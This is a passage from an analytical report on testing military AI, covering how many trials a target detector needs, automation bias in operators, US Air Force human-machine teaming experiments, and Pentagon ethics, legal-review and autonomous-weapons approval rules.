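Keeping more images from the same flights hardly helps. A hundred from each of the 30 flights would make 3,000 images, equivalent to 59 trials, and at this correlation no number of images from 30 flights can be equivalent to more than 60. To get the equivalent of 299 trials at ten images per flight, the testers would need 165 flights. The calculation is only approximate for a run with no misses, and such a run can't be used to estimate ρ, so testers have to take ρ from earlier tests in which the detector did fail. Running the same image twice adds nothing if the detector always gives the same answer (language models often don't).

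The trials must also be run in the conditions the claim covers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count trials within an "operational slice", such as one software version on dry city streets by day in one speed band. Even within a slice, they call the assumption that trials are independent approximate at best. If only 20 of the detector's clean trials were at dusk, the upper limit on its miss rate at dusk is about 14%, no matter how many trucks it found at noon.

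### What an alert is worth

A miss rate is the share of real trucks that the detector fails to flag. The chance that a box on the analyst's screen contains a truck depends on the detector's error rates and on how common trucks are, as the drone's mostly empty frames showed. Bayes' theorem combines these to give the share of alerts that are real.

Suppose 2% of the objects the drone flies over are real targets, so the odds that an object is a target are 2 to 98 before any alert. The detector has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of the other objects unboxed. A real target is 18 times as likely as another object to set off an alert (90% against 5%), so the odds after an alert are 36 to 98, and only about 27% of alerts are real targets.

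Raising sensitivity alone to 99% increases the share of alerts that are real to only 29%, while raising specificity alone to 99% increases it to 65%. The share also rises to 67% if one object in ten is a target, so an analyst might trust the same detector when it is observing an armoured division but not when it is observing a market town.

Requiring the analyst to confirm each box from a second source can help a great deal. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the object, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds become 648 to 98, or 87%. But that independence is doubtful. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar hope, that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Experiments showed less benefit than independence would imply, partly because some inputs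 are hard for every program. Similarly, a lorry that looks like a missile launcher from the air will probably look like one to the second sensor too.

Rare targets also complicate the test, because a realistic sample of 10,000 objects contains only 200 targets, too few for the 299 trials. Testers therefore add extra trucks, measure sensitivity and specificity separately, and combine them with the share of targets they expect in the theatre. They can do that only if their records separate misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that records showing that software failed, but not how, can support dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to be cautious.

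### Choosing which conditions to fly

Testers can run thousands of trials and still leave out the conditions that matter. Suppose they list ten factors, such as snow, nets, dusk and jamming, each either present or absent. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At one flight a day, trying each once would take nearly three years.

Changing one factor at a time is cheaper, but it would never show that a detector handles snow and nets separately but fails when snow covers the nets. In a designed experiment, testers fly all four combinations of snow and nets equally often, so that every flight provides information about both factors. They also randomize the order of the flights, so that they don't mistake a crew's growing skill for an effect of the weather.

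*Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) traces combinatorial testing back to this kind of experiment. The method gives up measuring each effect in order to cover more combinations of settings. Its basic tool is the covering array, a list of runs that includes every combination of settings for every pair of factors at least once. For ten factors with two settings each, six flights are enough. In the first flight, all ten factors have their easy setting. In the other five, each factor has its hard setting exactly three times, and no two factors use the same three flights, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three flights out of five. Any two of these trios share at least one flight, in which both factors are hard. Each trio also contains a flight that the other lacks, in which only its own factor is hard.

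The six flights can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Any three factors have eight joint settings, and six flights can include at most six of them, so at least a quarter of all three-way combinations go untested. Twelve well-chosen flights would cover them all. How much this matters depends on how many conditions a failure usually requires. Studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarised in its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, found that one or two factors triggered most software failures, and that nearly all involved no more than six. For a web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, one factor caused about 40% of the failures, two caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. The same article describes a medical device failure that pairwise tests would probably have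 missed, because it occurred only when four conditions coincided, including a charged battery and exactly 31 elapsed days.

These studies looked at ordinary software, in which the right combination of conditions usually triggers the fault every time. A learned detector might miss netted trucks in snow a third of the time, so it would have a two-thirds chance of passing the one flight that combines netting and snow. Covering arrays help testers find where to look, but measuring a failure rate there still takes repeated trials. NIST suggests measuring which combinations a data set covers, including in machine learning. Doing this before any test flights could show that 100,000 stored photographs include none of snow at dusk.

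### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures must be so rare that no feasible number of trials could show that they are rare enough. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every ten billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

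One shortcut is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would be enough, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagined an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. That observer should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run that long without failing.

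Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driving. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles for that estimate, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

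Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has since covered almost exactly the smaller distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An independent study of about 50 million of those miles, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, found 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Yet Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

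The evidence on injuries eventually came from cars that were already in service. An air force could similarly collect a lot of evidence about a detector from routine surveillance flights, but it couldn't collect evidence about attacks this way.

Most claims about military detectors don't involve failure rates anywhere near as low as one in a billion. A few hundred good trials can easily distinguish a recall of 60% from one of 90%. The argument that testing is infeasible matters for rare and grave errors, such as an autonomous weapon attacking friendly troops. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one engagement in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent engagements in which it never happened.

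### Ways around the arithmetic

One reply is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask an assessor for one limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a car already meets an ambitious safety goal. They then use the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief, to avoid adding assumptions the assessor never made. If the assessor is 90% confident that driverless cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the 275 million miles required fall to 69 million, but with only 10% confidence they rise to 476 million.

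The same method works for the detector. Suppose the developers aimed for a miss rate of 0.01%, and the buyer wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1%. In the least favourable case, the rate is either 0.01% or just over 1%. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds that the lower rate is the true one by about 1.01. An assessor who starts 90% confident of the lower rate has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, which takes 76 clean trials instead of 299. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs 517.

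The first assessor's confidence has therefore removed the need for more than 200 trials, so it needs to be justified. The obvious justification is the developer's careful process and good record, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a record can support. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%, which is close to the 90% the assessor wants. But a success here means a detector with a true miss rate of 0.01% or lower, and showing that would have taken about 30,000 trials without a miss for each of the five earlier products. Few developers have a record like that, and most can show only that customers didn't return their earlier products.

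Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had changed the limits of testing. They wrote that the main doubt was now often whether testers could trust the simulated test and the program that judges whether each result is correct. A million simulated flights can make the statistical uncertainty tiny without reducing that doubt.

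Testers can also concentrate on rare, difficult scenes. If they expect netted trucks in snow to make up 1% of encounters, they can devote a third of their flights to them and then count those results as only 1% of the overall figure. This technique, called importance sampling, produces failures much faster than waiting for them. The overall figure is wrong if netted trucks in snow turn out to be 20% of encounters, but the separate figure for those trucks is still useful. Butler and Finelli calculated that running tests faster than real time could work for a system that receives one input a day, but not for flight controls that receive ten a second.

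Sequential testing lets testers decide after each trial whether to stop. Suppose they want to pass a detector that misses 0.1% of trucks and reject one that misses 1%, with a 5% risk of error either way. The standard sequential test passes a detector after 326 clean trials. One miss adds about 254 trials to the requirement, and a second miss within roughly the first 185 trials fails the detector. This test rejects a good detector about 5% of the time, whereas requiring 299 clean trials would reject it about a quarter of the time. The testers have to fix the rule beforehand, because stopping whenever the results look good would pass too many bad detectors.

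For small, well-defined parts of a system, formal verification can replace trials. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification allows. For example, engineers can prove that a short piece of ordinary code never forwards a box whose coordinates lie outside the area the commander approved. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a simple safety system that can stop a car need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Formal verification cannot show that the detector recognises trucks, because nobody can write an exact definition of a truck in terms of pixels.

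A proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993, and the real surroundings may differ. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals, the code may forward a box over a village because the coordinates it received were inside the approved area, even though the proof is correct. The proof is still worth having because it rules out a class of errors that no number of flights could exclude, and testers can use those flights to test the navigation and the detector.

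Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that some engineers cited infeasibility arguments like theirs to defend certifying aircraft software by good practice alone, without any demonstrated failure rate. They objected that good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and that hardly anyone had collected evidence of how much it helps. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required. Ashmore (2014) takes a similar view from inside British defence research in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in some cases but probably not all, so standards are unlikely to require one. A programme that merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

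### The acceptable error and the actual war

No formula gives the miss rate that the targeting cell should accept. Kalra and Paddock treat how safe driverless cars are and how safe they should be as separate questions, and Littlewood and Strigini call the choice of acceptable risk a social and political decision. That choice may reasonably differ between civilian and military equipment. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civilian users of similar systems, because the sophisticated technology that protects troops from the enemy also makes equipment more likely to fail.

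The detector's users can lower the score at which it marks an object as a truck. It would then find more military trucks but also flag more farmers' lorries. Testers can measure both error rates at every setting, but somebody else has to decide, without the consent of the people in the lorries, how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one truck.

The formulas also can't show that the trials resemble the war. According to Richard and colleagues, established test methods require the range of possible behaviour to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. For the detector, that means the testers' trucks must resemble the ones it will meet, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make sure they don't. Suppose the detector misses every truck parked against a wall and no others, and such trucks made up 1% of the test. Its measured miss rate is 1%, and enough trials can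 make the confidence interval around that figure as narrow as the testers want. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it could park every truck against a wall and raise the miss rate to 100%.

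## Testing the operator and the machine together

The rule for the vehicle detector requires an analyst to accept or reject each box and a commander to decide whether to attack. Armed forces have legal and moral reasons for rules like this, and no test can settle those. But commanders also count on the rule to stop the detector's mistakes from leading to attacks. This works only if the analyst notices the mistakes in the time available, and testers can check whether that happens.

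Suppose developers improve the detector until only 10% of its boxes are wrong (the numbers are still invented), or 100 out of 1,000. An analyst who catches 60% of the errors lets 40 through, or 4% of all boxes. An analyst who catches 20% lets 80 through, or 8%. Both analysts follow the rule, but the second passes on twice as many errors.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check effectively whether people do. In their example, a system whose algorithm is 95% reliable can be less reliable overall than one whose algorithm is 90% reliable, if people struggle to correct the first one's errors. If people catch 20% of the first system's errors and 70% of the second's, 4% of the first system's outputs are still wrong after review,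 compared with 3% of the second's.

The analyst may also catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-relied on automation significantly more when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If developers halve the detector's error rate to 5%, but the analyst relaxes and catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, then 4% of boxes are wrong after review, the same as before.

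### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. It can cause errors of commission, as when an analyst accepts a box that a detector has wrongly drawn around a farmer's lorry, and errors of omission, as when an analyst overlooks a visible tank because the detector drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

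Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

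### Planting errors

A test of the analyst and the detector needs to cover at least the analyst alone, the detector alone, and the two together, all on comparable video. Testers need both solo results to tell whether the pair does better than the analyst alone and better than the detector alone.

Testers have to plant errors, because real ones may be too rare. If 1% of the boxes a system draws around trucks are wrong, an analyst has to review 1,000 boxes to see about ten errors, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds a box. Testers add wrong boxes in known places and delete some correct ones to see whether the analyst still finds the trucks. They then repeat the test with more screens, less time per box, or a radio operator who keeps interrupting.

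An analyst's actions are better evidence of reliance than stated trust, since someone can distrust a detector and still repeatedly accept its output. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 volunteers guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire while an AI teammate suggested routes. They could accept, reject or ignore each suggestion, and the researchers inferred trust from those choices. Ignored suggestions are worth recording separately, because an analyst who ignores a box drawn by a detector may have judged it to be wrong or may never have looked at it.

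The catch rate can mislead if testers report it alone. An analyst who rejects every fifth box without looking will catch about 20% of the errors, but will also throw away about 20% of the correct boxes. Testers therefore need to measure both how often the analyst accepts wrong boxes and how often the analyst rejects right ones. If the analyst rejects right and wrong boxes at the same rate, the review does not help separate them. The second rate matters especially for a detector that draws 13 false boxes for every truck, because an analyst who has just rejected 13 boxes in a row may well reject the truck too.

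People are also much harder to test in bulk than software. Suppose 20 analysts each see ten planted errors and catch 60% of them. That makes 200 results, but a careless analyst will miss many of the ten, so each analyst's results are correlated, as they were for images from the same flight. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 results are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, and the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 73%. Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems, and say that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate the human part.

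### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults from the general public, not military personnel, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After each answer, an adviser usually recommended "friend" or "enemy", and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right.

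In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is that people who know a little about AI are overconfident and trust it more than either novices or experts do.

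The problem with this interpretation is that changing an answer is a mistake only if there was good reason to trust the first one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by deferring to an adviser who supposedly can. The experiment is good evidence about who defers to AI, but weaker evidence about whether trained people abandon sound judgments.

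Kahn and colleagues came closer to answering that question in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, and counted only the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

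The cadets resisted bad advice about twice as well as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and teaching about AI explain this, but say they can't prove it. Their measure of AI background did not predict who made the mistake. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with 77% for the cadets. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in resisting bad advice, though I doubt that five practice rounds measure effort very well.

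The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as civilians. This figure is less alarming than it looks because it counts everyone who didn't change an answer after correct advice, apparently including people whose answer was already right. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so if the figure excluded those people, cadets would have to have started with a wrong answer in most of the trials with correct advice, which doesn't fit their practice scores. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Their design also can't detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

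Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, although the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label did not predict accuracy in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, it makes sense to trust a tested system more. The result also means that a misleading test report can put a bad system into service and then make its operators less likely to catch its errors.

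In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians with advice from a robot. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot's advice contradicted them at random. The robot's physical presence did not affect their trust, but a more human appearance raised it modestly.

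Results from volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. An analyst whose mistake could kill someone has more reason to check the machine's output than an online worker, but may also have less time.

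### The Las Vegas experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with serving personnel in a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025. American and Canadian personnel took part in the first, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said that average decision time fell sevenfold.

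In the second event, that summer, seven teams of developers watched crews work without help, then built and revised tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. They then compared crews with and without the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people alone, with comparable accuracy. A single adjustment to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

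Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the algorithm's options were viable. He described a tool proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options.

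Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, put the improvement at 16-fold, Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. The two men may have been timing different things. A 16-fold improvement would cut 16 minutes to one, and that minute might include some human review, which makes it the more useful figure for testing the operator and machine together. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person checking them all in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, a tool would have to rank its solutions and show only a few, so testers would also need to check what the ranking leaves out.

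British operators joined the third event, in September 2025, where the task was to produce whole courses of action, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool took less than a minute and that 97% of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

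The machine's win is striking, but the conditions favoured it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put operators under stress and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and the data were unclassified stand-ins for what the crews normally use. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. The headline also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, not with the best crew. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

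The published results include much less about the team, and they omit how often operators accepted an invalid plan or rejected a valid one. Frost predicted that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform" people or machines working independently, which is plausible but not a measurement. Henley reports that operators' trust grew during the third event. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to see the outputs as a good foundation, though not perfect. Her trust may well have been justified, but testers could only find out by giving her some bad plans and seeing whether she still noticed them.

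A follow-on experiment called MASH took place in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported in July that early trends again pointed to faster decisions, though analysts were still working on the data. A later DASH event put a member of the Space Force in charge of a joint crew and collected data on workload. It also used government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in one test environment, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The shared environment should make it easier to give several tools the same problems and the same planted errors.

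### Better than either alone

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to make such comparisons routine. Responses to the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, were due by 24 March. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes software that could test any company's AI against government benchmarks, attack it automatically with hostile prompts, and simulate operational stress and failing networks. Experts would use the software to assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

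According to the announcement, quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck, evaluation must show whether human-AI teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This standard is demanding because adding a person can make the results worse. At the third DASH event, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of the human planners'. A hypothetical reviewer might catch 60% of the tool's bad plans but also reject 10% of its good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the reviewer would reject 18 of the 30 bad ones and 97 of the 970 good ones, then write 115 replacements, of which about 55 would be valid at the human planners' rate. The team would finish with about 928 valid plans, 42 fewer than the machine alone. To beat the machine, this reviewer would have to reject fewer than 2% of its good plans.

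This calculation leaves out how bad each mistake is. A reviewer who stops one attack on a hospital may be well worth having, even if the force loses 42 decent plans because of the review, so testers should score grave errors separately. They should also try other arrangements, such as having the reviewer choose among the machine's plans instead of writing new ones. A commander might keep the human reviewer for legal or accountability reasons even if the team scored below the machine alone, but would then know how much worse the team performed.

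Adam Hepworth, an Australian Army officer and one of Helmer's co-authors, argues that traditional military governance often prescribes inputs and may not suit AI, and that forces should look at outcomes instead. For the detector, a mandatory two-day course for every analyst is an input, while the share of planted errors that analysts catch afterwards is an outcome. A force could keep the course and use the catch rate to find out whether it works.

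### Errors nobody expects

Participants in an experiment know somebody is watching, and they may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift. They also see far more errors than they would with a reliable machine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, gave each participant 12 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong, to match the 75% accuracy used in earlier studies. People who see a quarter of the advice fail have good reason to check the rest. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each box, with a detector that is wrong once in 100 boxes, sees an error only about every 50 minutes. Such an experiment therefore probably overestimates how often people would catch a reliable machine's errors. The indifference of online volunteers has the opposite effect, and there is no simple correction for both.

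Airport security partly solves this problem with screening machines that occasionally insert a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards. An armed force could do something similar with routine surveillance video, planting a false box every few hundred frames for months. It would need a very dependable way to remove the false target before anyone acted on it, which probably rules out the method for a cell directing live attacks.

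Months of use matter because an operator's trust in a system changes with experience. Kahn and colleagues' survey of the cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and each DASH event in 2025 lasted two weeks. Neither is long enough for an analyst to get used to a detector that is nearly always right, or to give up on one that keeps flagging haystacks. In his paper with Helmer, Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that testing must be repeated whenever the context of use changes, if necessary quickly and in the theatre of operations.

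Test programmes don't yet have settled methods for testing operators and machines together. Richard and colleagues left the supervision of AI agents out of their detailed assessment, partly because evidence about it requires studies of human subjects, which the 240 testing practices they reviewed did not include. They also point out that operators can match their reliance on a machine to its performance only if somebody has established what that performance is. For the detector, testers could give a unit a set of planted errors in its first week and a fresh set of equal difficulty three months later, keeping the model and the rule unchanged. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the share of wrong boxes getting through would double from 4% to 8%.

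## Principles, reviews and approvals

Before a unit receives the vehicle detector, officials also have to compare the project with a set of ethical principles, and a lawyer may review it. If developers turn it into an autonomous weapon, three senior Pentagon officials have to approve it as well. Testing alone isn't enough to make these decisions, though several depend on test results.

### Turning principles into requirements

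The programme office begins with the Department of Defense's five ethical principles, which *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) reproduces in full. Responsibility requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. Equity requires "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Traceability means that the staff involved understand the technology and can audit its data sources and design. A reliable system has well-defined uses and is tested for those uses throughout its life. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

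Only the reliability principle explicitly calls for testing. Testers could also check governability, for example by ordering the detector to shut down in mid-flight. But the equity principle requires only steps to reduce bias, so a programme office could satisfy it by recording that it had added photographs of lorries from several countries, even if the detector still flagged farm lorries from one of them twice as often as those from the others.

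In 2021 a Pentagon memo added six tenets, covering governance, troops' trust in the systems, the product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. A year later the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway set out 64 actions to put them into practice. The detector's programme office would use the tenets to write requirements, identify risks and plan monitoring, with guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and would end up with a set of documents. The tenets encourage verification and real-time monitoring but don't set a score the detector must reach.

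The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets aren't binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work, said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction, but that people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important (NPR, via KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Testers can't do much with a phrase like "well-defined uses" until someone translates it into numbers. The directive gives this job to the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who must write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. For the detector, "reliable" might become a requirement to find 90% of trucks in snow with no more than two false boxes per truck, and testers could then show that the detector fails to meet it.

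### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states parties that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directives require legal reviews of new weapons. Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that troops cannot direct it at a particular military target. Their legal opinion may restrict how troops can use the weapon.

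Article 36 does not mention test data. Lawyers can learn a good deal about a rifle bullet from its design and a few firings. But if a weapon picks its own targets with a learned detector, whether its effects are indiscriminate depends on how often the detector mistakes civilian lorries for targets in the places where troops will use it, and nobody can tell that from the design. Even with test data, lawyers still have to judge how many such errors would make the weapon indiscriminate, because no treaty gives a number.

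The detector on the camera drone probably doesn't count as a weapon, since it only draws boxes around objects in the image. But "means or method of warfare" is arguably broad enough to include software that helps choose targets, and a cautious government would review such software.

The Pentagon's recent policy on counter-drone equipment, by contrast, favors faster and lighter review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the required information, and exempts non-weapons such as passive sensors from extensive review. (Hegseth has since reissued the memo, according to the headline of Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) The memo does not cover a truck detector, but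 a drone that carries only a camera is also a passive sensor. Lawyers can read a test report in ten days but usually can't commission another test, so the quality of their review is limited by the testing already done.

### Three versions of the same detector

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, called the January 2023 edition the first major update since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

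The directive's requirements for the detector depend on what the developers attach it to. A camera drone that reports to a targeting cell is outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The directive also excludes mines and cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that it excludes cyber systems because several other policies already governed them.

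If the developers put the detector in a small munition that circles over an area and attacks only the vehicles an analyst has selected, the munition is a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing for it, however the Pentagon buys it. Together with training and doctrine, the tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the munition will work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The munition must also keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator.

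These requirements are demanding and closely resemble the operational trial in which an opposing force tries to make the detector fail, so the directive is not an alternative to testing. But the word "sufficient" doesn't set a numerical threshold. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so somebody has to supply figures before testers can tell whether the munition meets them.

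Finally, suppose the munition can select and attack a truck without further human action. It is now an autonomous weapon, and it normally needs a senior review as well as the tests. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it.

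Before the first approval, the officials examine the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing, because there is no finished weapon to test. They need test results for the second approval, and one condition listed in a Department of War summary is that the weapon has demonstrated appropriate performance, reliability and effectiveness "under realistic conditions".

The developers can't avoid the review by adding a mode in which the analyst selects the targets, since a weapon with both modes still needs approval. They would also need new approvals if they changed the algorithm, targets or intended environment so much that the weapon no longer matched what officials had approved.

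Semi-autonomous weapons escape the senior review, and so do some autonomous ones:

- weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects and not people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

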